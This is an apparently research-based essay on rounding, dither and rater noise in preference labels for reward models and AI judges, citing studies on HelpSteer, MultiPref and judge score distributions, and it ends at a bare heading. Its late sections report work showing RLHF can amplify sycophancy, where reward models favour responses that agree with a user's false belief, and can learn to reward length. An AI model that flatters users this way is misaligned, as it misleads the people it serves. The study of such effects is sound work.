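With adaptive thresholds, the first threshold can affect every later answer. If it pulls the rater's judgement 30% of the way towards itself and the effect lasts, a sequence that starts at 5 will converge on 5.9, and one that starts at 8 will converge on 6.8. Both results look precise but are wrong. Economists call this starting-point bias. Veronesi, Alberini and Cooper (2005), in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, examine how much it distorts surveys that follow the first price with a second. Randomising the first threshold at least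 makes the bias visible, because without the bias, groups that start at 5 and at 8 should reach the same average.

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers named their own amounts, so no suggested price could anchor them. But this requires people to produce a number, which the referendum format was meant to avoid.

### Comparing with a randomly chosen response

The threshold can be another response to the same prompt instead of a number. The interface picks a reference response at random from a pool and shows it next to the response under test. The rater chooses the better one, and the interface records the reference and the winner. If the rater is consistent, the share of comparisons a response wins is the share of the pool it beats.

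People seem to agree more about comparisons than about scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the rank correlation between each annotator and the group ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The annotators still had different thresholds for calling a tie. Some never called one, while others called ties in up to 26% of comparisons.

A response's share of wins gives its rank in the pool, not its score. Suppose half the references lie between 6 and 7, and a fifth lie above 7. Improving a response from 6 to 7 then raises its share of wins by 50 percentage points, while improving one from 7 to 10 raises it by only 20. An analyst who wants scores must estimate the quality of the references, for example by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons among them. If that estimate puts the whole pool half a point too high, every response compared with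 it will also score half a point too high, and more comparisons with the same pool will not reveal the error.

The method also needs a pool of references for every prompt, and a randomly chosen reference will often be so obviously better or worse than the response under test that the comparison adds little. Quality may also have more than one dimension. If a reference is more accurate but duller than the response, the rater's choice depends on how much they care about each quality, so the same reference sets different thresholds for different people. Showing the two responses in random order, as developers often do, offsets a preference for one position but does not increase resolution.

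### Asking raters to randomise their own answers

A rater who values a response at 6.3 could answer 7 with 30% probability and 6 otherwise. The answers would average 6.3 and have the same distribution as if the rater had added uniform noise one step wide and then rounded to the nearest whole number.

However, people are poor at producing randomness on demand. They tend to alternate too regularly, and a rater might simply give the likelier answer every time, which brings back the rounding error. The analyst cannot correct for this, because only the rater knows the intended probability. A ten-sided die would solve the problem. A rater whose value is 6.3 would answer 7 on a roll of 1, 2 or 3, and 6 otherwise. But a rater who can follow that rule already knows the value and could type it in. One typed answer would record it exactly, whereas with the die the rater would have to give 84 answers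 to bring the standard error down to 0.05. Apart from protecting the rater's privacy, the die is useful only if the system cannot accept a decimal.

### Random rounding in reward modelling

A computer can do this kind of random rounding reliably. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the closest existing test of dither for reward models. They treat a preference label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer response A to response B. A share of 1 means everyone prefers A, and 0.5 means opinion is evenly split. Their central assumption is that labels average out to the true share, however many levels the scale has.

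They prove that this is possible on any scale whose levels extend at least as far as the true share on both sides. If the share $z$ lies between levels $a$ and $b$, the label should be

$$b \text{ with probability } \frac{z-a}{b-a}, \quad \text{and } a \text{ otherwise}$$

On a scale with three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, a share of 0.7 is labelled 1 with 40% probability and 0.5 with 60% probability, so the label averages 0.7. The paper also proves that every labelling rule with the right average is a mixture of two-level rules like this one.

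Their second result concerns the training loss, which has the same form as the label-smoothing loss, with the label in place of the smoothed target. Averaging it over the random rounding therefore gives the same loss as using the unrounded label of 0.7. So with unlimited data, two-level labels would lead to the same reward model as unrounded ones.

With limited data, coarser labels are noisier. For a share of 0.7, the variance of the label is 0.21 with two levels, 0.06 with three, and 0.02 with the five levels that Liu and colleagues used in their experiment (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1). The unrounded share has no such variance. Liu and colleagues prove that models trained on finer labels have less capacity to fit this noise, so their performance on the training data is a better guide to their performance on new data.

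In the experiment, the labels came from a reward model, not from people. Liu and colleagues scored a public set of about 77,000 pairs of responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They turned the score differences into probabilities, scaled so that many fell between 0.6 and 0.7, because human datasets contain many weak preferences. They then rounded the probabilities at random to two, three or five levels and trained smaller reward models on each version. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which was not part of the training data, averaged over five training runs.

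| Labels | Llama model, 1 billion parameters | Gemma model, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.767 | 0.824 |
| Three levels | 0.802 | 0.858 |
| Five levels | 0.810 | 0.858 |
| Unrounded | 0.819 | 0.870 |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the scale hardly mattered. The Llama model's accuracy there rose only from 0.933 with two levels to 0.938 without rounding, about as much as it typically varied between runs.

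Liu and colleagues rounded all three coarse sets at random, so their experiment doesn't show whether randomising helped. Without a set that rounded each probability to the nearest level, the table shows only what randomly rounded labels lose as the scale gets coarser. Ordinary two-level rounding would turn 0.7 and 0.95 into the same label, losing the difference in strength, but it would never favour the less popular response. Random rounding preserves the difference on average, but it labels the 0.7 pair the wrong way round 30% of the time. Which of these effects matters more for accuracy would have to be tested.

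Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether randomising improves accuracy. They rounded the probabilities to three levels and trained models on 32,768 comparisons, leaving out the ties in one version. All the original probabilities were at least 0.5, so the remaining labels always favoured the response the scoring model preferred, as ordinary rounding would. Accuracy was 0.766 for Llama and 0.832 for Gemma, about the same as with random two-level labels on more than twice as many comparisons. These results give no sign that randomising improved accuracy, but this comparison isn't fair either, because leaving out ties also selected pairs with stronger preferences.

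### Random and fixed labels compared

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) directly compares three ways of training image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures with a record of how many people chose each label. One classifier learned from the majority label. Another learned from a label drawn at random from the votes, with a new draw for each pass through the data. A third learned from the vote shares. Each classifier was scored on how well it predicted the full distribution of votes, with a lower score being better. The classifier trained on majority labels scored 0.728, the one trained on drawn labels 0.505 and the one trained on vote shares 0.510.

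Random labels therefore did much better than fixed ones and about as well as the unrounded data. Keeping the same draw for 50 passes worsened the score from 0.503 to 0.669. A developer can only keep drawing new labels if the votes are still stored, so the method is a way to use stored information during training and offers little to someone who has a single coarse rating of each item. With only five votes per image, random labels scored slightly better than vote shares, at 0.560 against 0.586.

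Reward models don't always learn the strength of a preference, even when the votes are available. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes models trained on each annotator's label as a separate example, which kept disagreements in the data. The models still predicted similar reward gaps for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. Liu and colleagues' result about expected loss describes what ideal training would achieve, and these models fell short of it.

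Finer labels can also be worse than coarse ones if the underlying quantity has only two values. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers models that judge individual steps in a solution. The developers estimated each step's correctness by having a model complete the solution eight times. After they filtered the data, yes-or-no labels did substantially better than labels based on the share of successful completions. A step is either right or wrong, and an estimate from eight attempts is noisy.

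### What later work adds

More recent work on reward models has mostly tried to use finer human judgements directly. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds between levels of preference from the data, whereas Liu and colleagues assign a number to each level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes training on the fraction of annotators who prefer a response and on coarse labels of its quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that outputs a probability for each rating, with some responses also labelled good, normal or bad. Adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

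The numerical meaning of the levels remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests existing strength labels from HelpSteer3 by setting aside one annotator's judgement and predicting its direction from the others'. The results support using the labels as a sign of how likely people are to agree, but don't show that the levels are evenly spaced or correspond to particular probabilities.

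Afsharrad and colleagues also tried adding noise to finished human labels by moving labels in HelpSteer2, an earlier version of the dataset, up or down one level at random. Accuracy on RewardBench was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.846 when they moved every label, and between 0.808 and 0.829 when they moved only some. As the data-processing inequality predicts for noise added after rounding, there was no clear gain. Accuracy also seems too blunt a measure to detect a modest change in resolution, as with Wu's swapped labels.

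Nobody appears to have tested dither on human judgements. Repeated searches of the literature and the web found no trial that randomised human raters' scales or thresholds to train a reward model. Researchers could randomly assign raters to a fixed five-point scale, yes-or-no questions with evenly spaced thresholds, or whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, with the same number of answers per response in each group. They would need to check how well the resulting models predict the strength of preferences as well as their direction, because dither is supposed to recover strength.

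## How much noise human raters and AI judges already supply

Some converters are noisy enough to need no added dither. A developer can check whether human raters are too by asking several of them to judge the same response, or by asking one rater to judge it twice. Where developers have published enough detail to tell, the ratings usually vary by half a step or more, which is as much noise as manufacturers usually add to a converter.

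### How much raters disagree with each other

The most useful figures come from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which at least three people scored the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, measure agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the average squared difference between two people's scores for the same response with the difference that random pairing of scores would give. A kappa of 1 means that raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce. If raters use the scale in roughly the same way, the noise in a single rating is

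$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} = \sigma_{\text{total}}\sqrt{1-\kappa}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, about 1.27 points in HelpSteer2. The table applies this formula to three stages of HelpSteer2 and to HelpSteer3, whose preference scores run from −3 to 3 with a standard deviation of 1.95.

| Ratings | Kappa | Noise, in steps | Noise before rounding, in steps |
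|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, first collection | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer2, after clearer instructions and checks | 0.706 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| HelpSteer2, after removing large disagreements | 0.791 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| HelpSteer3, after similar filtering | 0.890 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The last column excludes the variance that rounding adds (1/12 of the squared step size), leaving only the part that can act as dither. The three HelpSteer2 figures are approximate because they use the spread of scores in the finished dataset.

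The lower figures are partly a result of the filtering. When the first three HelpSteer2 raters differed by more than 2 points, the developers recruited two more and kept the three scores that agreed most. For example, if the first three people gave 0, 3 and 4 and the next two gave 1 and 3, the developers would keep 3, 3 and 4. All five scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 and an average of 2.2, while the three kept have a standard deviation of 0.6 and an average of 3.3. Over the whole project, the developers and their supplier discarded about half the annotations.

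HelpSteer3's filter also hides how often people disagree about direction. Wang and colleagues dropped any pair whose three remaining scores differed by more than 2. The scale has no zero, so a −1 can appear alongside a 1 but not a 2. If one rater called a response "better" (a score of 2), no rater left in the record can have preferred the other one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that when the other annotators agreed on a direction and their preference was moderate or strong, the held-out annotator took the same side 100% of the time. The filter probably explains this result, since it would produce that figure by itself.

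Unfiltered preferences are much noisier. *Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.389 for the preferences implied by all the HelpSteer2 scores, and 0.268 for MultiPref. MultiPref's kappa means that about 73% of the variance in its labels comes from people disagreeing about the same pair. If those labels were spread evenly over the five answers, the noise would be about 1.2 steps.

Raters also disagree when they simply choose between two responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that new annotators relabeled preference data that originally had one annotator per item. They matched the original choice 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The people who collected the original data had agreed with their annotators 63% of the time. Two raters would match 59% of the time if each independently picked the more popular response in 71% of cases.

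Some raters agree too closely to supply their own dither. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. If those scores were spread evenly over a five-point scale, the noise would be about 0.26 of a step after rounding and roughly 0.12 before it. Responses with latent values of 2.9 and 3.1 would both average 3.00, and a hundred more such raters would not separate them. Randomised thresholds could help, because the near-perfect agreement comes partly from everyone rounding the same way.

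### The same person asked twice

Two people may disagree because their tastes differ, so only repeated ratings by the same person show how much that person's judgement varies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with scales from 0 to 100. They estimated that the difference between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 15 points. That difference includes the noise in both scores, so a single score has a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{2}$, or about 10.6 points.

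On a five-level scale covering the same range, one step is 25 points, so the noise is 0.42 of a step. By the formula for Gaussian dither, that would leave a rounding error of less than 1% of a step in a long-run average. One person's inconsistency would therefore supply nearly enough noise, before adding differences between people. The estimate is rough because some of the repeats used similar rather than identical prompts.

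People are also inconsistent in direct comparisons. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons, they made the same choice for 59% of their slight preferences and 74% of their strong ones. If the repeated choices were independent and ties are ignored, these figures imply that participants picked the better response 71% and 85% of the time. Both estimates are below 92%, the rate at which a choice is most informative about the size of a gap, so extra noise would have made each choice less informative. The estimates are uncertain because there were so few cases, and they are probably a little too low because a change from a preference to a tie counted as disagreement.

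The researchers responded by training and testing their model only on the strong preferences, which left 291 of 673 choices. This gives cleaner evidence about which option people prefer, but it removes the weak preferences, whose frequent reversals would have shown how small a gap can be.

Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. The noise in a single rating would have been only 0.71 of a step if every repeat had moved by a full point, and 0.5 if half of them had. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality.

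### What surplus noise costs

Once the noise reaches half a step, averaging removes nearly all the rounding error, and the difficulty is collecting enough ratings. If ratings of the same response have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps, separating two responses 0.2 apart by two standard errors requires

$$0.2 = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}, \qquad n = 200\,\sigma^2$$

With a standard deviation of one step, each response needs 200 ratings. Adding independent noise of half a step raises the variance from 1 to 1.25 and the number of ratings to 250. The extra 50 ratings buy nothing, because the rounding error left in the average was already negligible. (The table of Gaussian dither gave 217 ratings for one step of noise because it measured the noise before rounding.)

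| Noise already in the ratings, in steps | Ratings of each response | With half a step of added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (HelpSteer2, filtered) | 67 | 117 |
| 0.69 (HelpSteer2, after improvements) | 95 | 145 |
| 0.93 (HelpSteer2, first collection) | 173 | 223 |
| 1.00 | 200 | 250 |

Adding noise requires 50 more ratings in every row, so the proportional increase is largest for the most consistent raters. In the first row, it raises the number of ratings needed by three quarters to remove an error of about 0.002 of a step.

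Real datasets fall far short of these numbers. With three ratings per response, two averages must differ by 0.95 of a step to be two standard errors apart if the noise is 0.58, and by 1.5 steps if it is 0.93. Clearer instructions would help such a project far more than dither, as long as the noise stays above about half a step. Going from the third row to the second saves 78 ratings per response.

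### When natural noise does not work as dither

Averaging requires several ratings of the same item, but many preference datasets have only one. Kaufmann and colleagues kept just one of the four MultiPref labels for each pair, to imitate how developers usually collect data. Like dither, noise makes a single rating less accurate, and with one step of noise a rating is typically off by about one step. When each item has only one rating, any averaging has to happen inside the reward model, across responses that share features.

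Asking one person many times is a poor substitute for asking many people. A rater who remembers giving a 3 will probably give another 3, and a hundred copies of the same answer contain no more detail than one. Partial memory does almost as much harm. If the errors in a person's repeated answers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, ten answers are worth 1.2. This is why studies of repeated ratings hide the earlier answers, wait several days or reverse the order of the responses.

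Forgetting doesn't solve the whole problem, because each person also has a constant leaning. Suppose people's average opinions of a response differ with a standard deviation of 0.8, and each person's own answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of 100 answers from one randomly chosen person then has a standard error of 0.80, compared with 0.09 for the average of one answer from each of 100 people.

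Differences in how people use a scale can also act as dither. If one rater gives a 4 to anything above 3.3 and another only to responses above 3.7, the effect is the same as randomising the threshold. Training can remove this variation. Once everyone has learned to switch from 3 to 4 at 3.5, raters who agree that a response is worth 3.3 will all give it a 3. If the common threshold is in the wrong place, all the raters share the resulting error, and averaging will not remove it.

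A large standard deviation doesn't guarantee useful noise either. If raters were perfectly consistent 80% of the time and otherwise picked a number from 1 to 5 at random, their ratings of a response at 3.3 would have a standard deviation of 0.63, close to the figures for HelpSteer2. But a response at 3.4 would get the same mixture of ratings, and both would average 3.0. Random answers don't depend on the latent value, so they have the same effect as flipping finished labels.

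Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes gave different scores to an identical exchange. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 as "non-attitudes", answers with no real opinion behind them, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations and cover only inconsistent cases, so the shares do not apply to ratings in general.

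The size of the changes is more direct evidence. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, including some that made the same request in different words. The two scores for the same request were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time. A normal distribution that fits this figure would put about 3.5% of the differences above 30 points, but 16.7% were that large. Much of the variation therefore comes from occasional big changes rather than the small wobble around a latent value that makes good dither. A developer can check by looking at where repeated ratings land. Ratings that move between 3 and 4 are promising, whereas a long run of 3s with an occasional 1 or 5 suggests lapses.

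The inconsistency in PluriHarms also did not average to zero. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random answering could contribute to this pattern, because random scores on a 100-point scale average 50 and would lower the average for a very harmful prompt.

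Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who answers inconsistently, choosing A over B in 75% of contexts, may have a weak preference for A, and that developers can reasonably train on it. They object to giving the same treatment to answers that depend on wording or reflect no preference at all. They suggest including a small set of repeated items in each dataset to tell these cases apart.

Strong but opposed tastes create another kind of unhelpful variation. *Diverging Preferences* reports that in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Among the disagreements it examined, verbosity played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

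Suppose half the raters consider a short answer two steps better than a long one, and the other half consider it two steps worse, so the vote splits 50–50. If the short answer becomes 0.2 of a step better for everyone, the gaps change to 2.2 and −1.8, but nobody changes sides and the vote stays the same. On a graded scale, the ratings still round to 2 and −2. Although the raters disagree widely, none of them is close enough to a threshold for the small improvement to change their rating.

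### Keeping the detail when combining ratings

The average of the ratings preserves whatever detail natural noise has recovered, and so does the share of votes when raters choose between two responses. A majority vote rounds the result again, so a pair that splits 60–40 gets the same label as one that splits 90–10. Taking the median of several star ratings loses detail in a similar way. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have an average of 3.4 but a median of 3.

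More voters make the problem worse. The table shows how often the majority label would favour response A.

| Number of voters | If 60% of people prefer A | If 90% of people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% |
| 101 | 98% | nearly 100% |

A reward model trained on single votes for many similar pairs can learn the difference between a 60% preference and a 90% preference. If each label is instead the majority vote of 101 raters, both preferences look almost unanimous. The developer would have paid for 100 extra votes per pair and received labels that identify the preferred response more reliably but contain less information about how strongly raters prefer it.

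The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* show this effect. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average win probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed, and still 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every annotation separately reduced these averages to 67% and 58%.

Discarding ties also exaggerates preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues left out ties, which made up 26% of the annotations in the version of MultiPref they used. If 40% of people prefer A, 10% prefer B and the rest see no difference, dropping the ties gives A 80% of the vote. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives A 65%. HelpSteer3's developers released the pairs whose average score rounded to zero but likewise did not train their reward models on them, although those pairs are evidence that some gaps are very small.

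Developers who already collect several ratings can easily avoid these problems by storing the individual answers. They can then train on the vote share, or on each vote as a separate example.

### Reading an AI judge's whole distribution

An AI judge's answers may barely vary when it is asked the same question again. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.99 out of 1. Averaging them would recover little extra detail, much like averaging repeated readings from a converter without dither.

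A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or number before it writes one. A developer with access to those probabilities can read them directly when the model is about to give a score. Suppose an AI judge assigns 80% to a score of 7 and 20% to 8 for one response, and 60% to 7 and 40% to 8 for another. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so the responses tie. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 7.2 for the first response and 7.4 for the second.

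These averages resemble the output of a dithered converter, but they come from uncertainty already in the model's output rather than from added noise. If a developer sampled many scores from the judge instead, their average would approach the same value. Using the probabilities gives the exact average in one step.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests whether an AI judge's average score is more accurate than its most likely one. The paper compares the two for four judges and three judgement formats, with and without written reasoning, on the four parts of RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human judgements. The average was more accurate in 92 of the 120 comparisons.

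Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9 without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The average score picked the right response in 72% of those cases. Since a tie counts as half right, this should raise accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points. Accuracy actually rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

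The average score also reflected how divided people were better than the most likely score did. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with the average human verdict and found a mean squared error of 0.097 using the average score and 0.145 using the most likely score.

Using a finer scale worked less well than reading the probabilities. With 99 levels instead of 9, the share of ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. GPT-4o may have repeated a few scores and left most of the extra levels unused. However, Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, and rounding GPT-4o's average score to the nearest of 99 levels left only 3% of pairs tied.

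Written reasoning narrowed the judges' score distributions. On the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell from 0.82 of a step without reasoning to 0.31 with it. Llama's fell from 0.81 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues explain that the judge writes out one line of reasoning before it gives a score, so the final probabilities no longer reflect other conclusions it might have reached.

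This loss of spread mattered most when the developer used the average score, which depends on the spread. Across the four judges, removing the reasoning improved RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 percentage points with the average score and by 1.4 points with the most likely score. Reasoning still helped small judges choose directly between two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Wang and colleagues tested only brief explanations and did not try averaging over many separate lines of reasoning, which might recover the lost spread.

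The order of averaging and rounding matters for AI judges, as it does for human votes. Judges often change their answer when the two responses swap places, so developers ask in both orders. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other. Rounding each probability to a verdict gives one vote for A and one for B, a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives 65%, so A wins. In one test with Llama, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

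*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to contradictions between a judge's scores and its comparisons. It asked judges to score on a finer scale, took the average, and converted it back to the original range. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of pairs on which scores and comparisons conflicted fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. This measure favours the new method because it counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner. Breaking those ties with a coin toss would remove about half of these conflicts. But the full method also made the judges' comparisons 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model.

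An average can also hide how uncertain a judge is. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both average 4. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the full distributions from six small judges before calculating a score, and learns how much weight to give each judge on each example. Over ten combinations of dataset and scale, its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when every judge had equal weight. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, but the difference between this and 0.383 was within the margin of error. Adding six more combinations gave clearer evidence that the method improves on the best single judge.

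They also tested scales with 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 levels. Each scale worked best for at least one pairing of judge and dataset, while the average score beat the most likely score in most cases. It therefore seems safer for a developer to decide in advance to use the average score than to settle on a number of levels.

All these methods need a distribution with some spread. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that language models are often overconfident and put nearly all their probability on a few answers. A judge that gives 99.9% probability to a score of 7 has an average of almost exactly 7, even if a person might draw a finer distinction. Chen and colleagues trained judges to reproduce the share of people who chose each answer, and the resulting distributions matched human ones better than those of judges trained only on the most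 common answer. The extra detail here comes from disagreements among human raters, which the developers had to preserve for the training to work.

The probabilities leave out some of what a judge has computed. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), language models judged whether solutions to math problems were correct. Gulati and Wunder call a yes-or-no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability of "yes", because it creates many ties and discards most of the ranking. They also trained a classifier on the judge's internal activity, using solutions already marked as right or wrong. If a person could review only 5% of the answers, ranking them with this classifier instead of the probability of "yes" caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. The classifier was less accurate on a different set of problems.

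## Why noise leaves bias in place

Most of the human ratings described above already vary enough for averaging to remove nearly all the rounding error. With enough ratings, a developer can measure raters' average judgement very precisely. That average may still be wrong, because neither dither nor rater noise changes the errors raters share.

### The average settles on what raters perceive

Let $x$ be the value a developer wants to measure, such as how helpful a response really is, and let $b(x)$ be the amount by which raters misjudge it on average. A rater's latent value is then $x + b(x) + e$, where $e$ is rater noise that averages to zero. Suppose the interface adds uniform dither $v$, one step wide, and rounds the sum. As the proof for converters showed, the average output over such dither equals the input. Here the input is the rater's latent value, so

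$$E_v\left[Q(x + b(x) + e + v)\right] = x + b(x) + e$$

Averaging over raters removes $e$ and leaves $x + b(x)$. Dither cannot separate $x$ from $b(x)$, because the calculation uses only their sum. Subtractive dither doesn't help either, because the record contains $v$ but not $b(x)$.

More ratings therefore make a developer more confident in the wrong value. Suppose a response is worth 3.20 but raters perceive it as 3.45. With dither, 45% of its ratings are 4 and the rest are 3. After 10 ratings, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 3.14 to 3.76, which includes the true value. After 100 ratings, it runs from 3.35 to 3.55 and no longer includes the true value. After 10,000, it runs from 3.44 to 3.46.

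Comparisons have the same limit. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which a user states a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Assuming that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters and that there are unlimited comparisons, they prove that the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average reward exactly when the raters' choices favour agreement, measured in log-odds and averaged over pairs.

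Agreement between raters does not rule out bias, because a shared bias makes them agree more. Suppose true quality and rater noise each have a variance of 1, so that two raters' scores correlate at 0.50. If all raters also favor longer responses, and this adds a variance of 0.25 unrelated to quality, the correlation rises to 0.56. The agreement figures for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 therefore measure noise but not bias.

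In *Categorization errors and differences in the quality of questions across countries*, the survey researchers Oberski, Saris and Hagenaars (2009) similarly separate random error from the systematic effect of a question's format. They also divide the error from using categories into two parts. If a survey records age as one of three groups, scored 1, 2 and 3, it lumps together people of different ages, and the groups' average ages may not be equally spaced. Dither narrow enough to stay near one boundary can recover differences that the lumping hides, but it does not correct the unequal spacing.

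Unequal spacing is the counterpart of a converter's INL. Raters might, for example, be too generous to mediocre responses on a scale from 0 to 10. If their error is zero at both ends and rises smoothly to 1 in the middle, a response worth 5 gets an average rating of 6. An improvement from 0 to 1 then raises the average rating by 1.36, while one from 9 to 10 raises it by only 0.64. These raters distort the distances between responses but keep the responses in the right order, like the bowed converter that reads 125 for an input of 128.

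A converter's INL depends only on the voltage, but a rater's error may depend on a response's length, tone or agreement with the user as well as its quality, so two equally good responses can receive different errors. Developers also have no responses of known quality on which to measure $b(x)$, and Chan and colleagues' simulations showed that a wrong model of the rater can badly distort the estimates.

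### When finer resolution does harm

Suppose response A is worth 3.40 and response B is worth 3.20, but raters add 0.25 to B because it is longer. They perceive A as 3.40 and B as 3.45. Plain rounding gives both a 3, so the responses tie. With dither, 40% of A's ratings and 45% of B's are 4s, so the averages settle at 3.40 and 3.45, and the developer ranks the worse response first.

With 100 ratings of each response, B comes out ahead about 76% of the time, and with 1,000 about 99% of the time. Tossing a coin to break the tie would have put A first half the time.

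Plain rounding does better here only because it hides the bias along with the difference in quality. For other pairs, it hides a lead that dither would have revealed. The table covers many pairs in which the worse response is always longer and gains 0.25 from the bias. The true leads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pairs fall anywhere relative to the thresholds, and the dithered averages come from unlimited ratings.

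| True lead of the better response | Correct with plain rounding and a coin toss for ties | Correct with dither |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 1 | 69% | 100% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 75% |

Even in this unfavourable case, dither raises the total number of correct rankings. But it turns nearly random rankings of the closest pairs into consistent mistakes in the same direction. A reward model trained on tied pairs learns that the two responses are about equally good, which is nearly true. If B wins consistently, the model learns to reward length itself.

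### How noise can create bias

At the top of a scale, rater noise lowers the average just as triangular dither does in a converter. Suppose two responses are both worth 4.8 on a scale that ends at 5. Raters agree about the first, and with uniform dither its ratings average 4.8. Half of them perceive the second as 5.4 and half as 4.2. Raters can give at most 5, so the second response averages (5 + 4.2)/2 = 4.6. It would rank below a response worth 4.7 that everyone judges alike. At the bottom of the scale, noise raises the average for the same reason.

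In comparisons, noise pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose raters compare two responses with the same reference. The first is better than the reference by 1, and raters judge the difference with logistic noise of scale 0.5, so it wins 88% of the time. The second is better by 1.5 but harder to judge, with a noise scale of 2, so it wins only 68% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that assumes a noise scale of 1 for both gives estimated leads of 2.0 and 0.75, which ranks the better response second.

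Deliberate noise could correct this error. Uniform dither from −20 to 20 would make the difference between the two noise scales negligible and bring the win rates to 52.5% and 53.75%, which puts the responses in the right order. However, separating those rates by two standard errors would take nearly 13,000 comparisons of each response.

Pooling people with different tastes can also reverse an order. Suppose half the raters prefer A by 1 and choose very consistently, with a noise scale of 0.25. The other half prefer B by 2 but choose erratically, with a noise scale of 2. On average, people value B more, by 0.5. Yet A wins 98% of the first group's comparisons and 27% of the second's, or 63% overall, because the first group's consistency gives it more influence on the result.

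A developer who sees only the pooled choices may be unable to detect this. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons between two responses cannot identify the mixture of tastes behind them. To identify it, a developer would need raters to rank at least three responses at a time.

Shapira and colleagues describe a related reversal across responses. Suppose an agreeing response gets 60% of the vote against each of nine corrective responses but only 1% against a tenth. It wins 54% of all votes, yet its Bradley-Terry reward is slightly below the average of the ten, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins in log-odds.

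### Length

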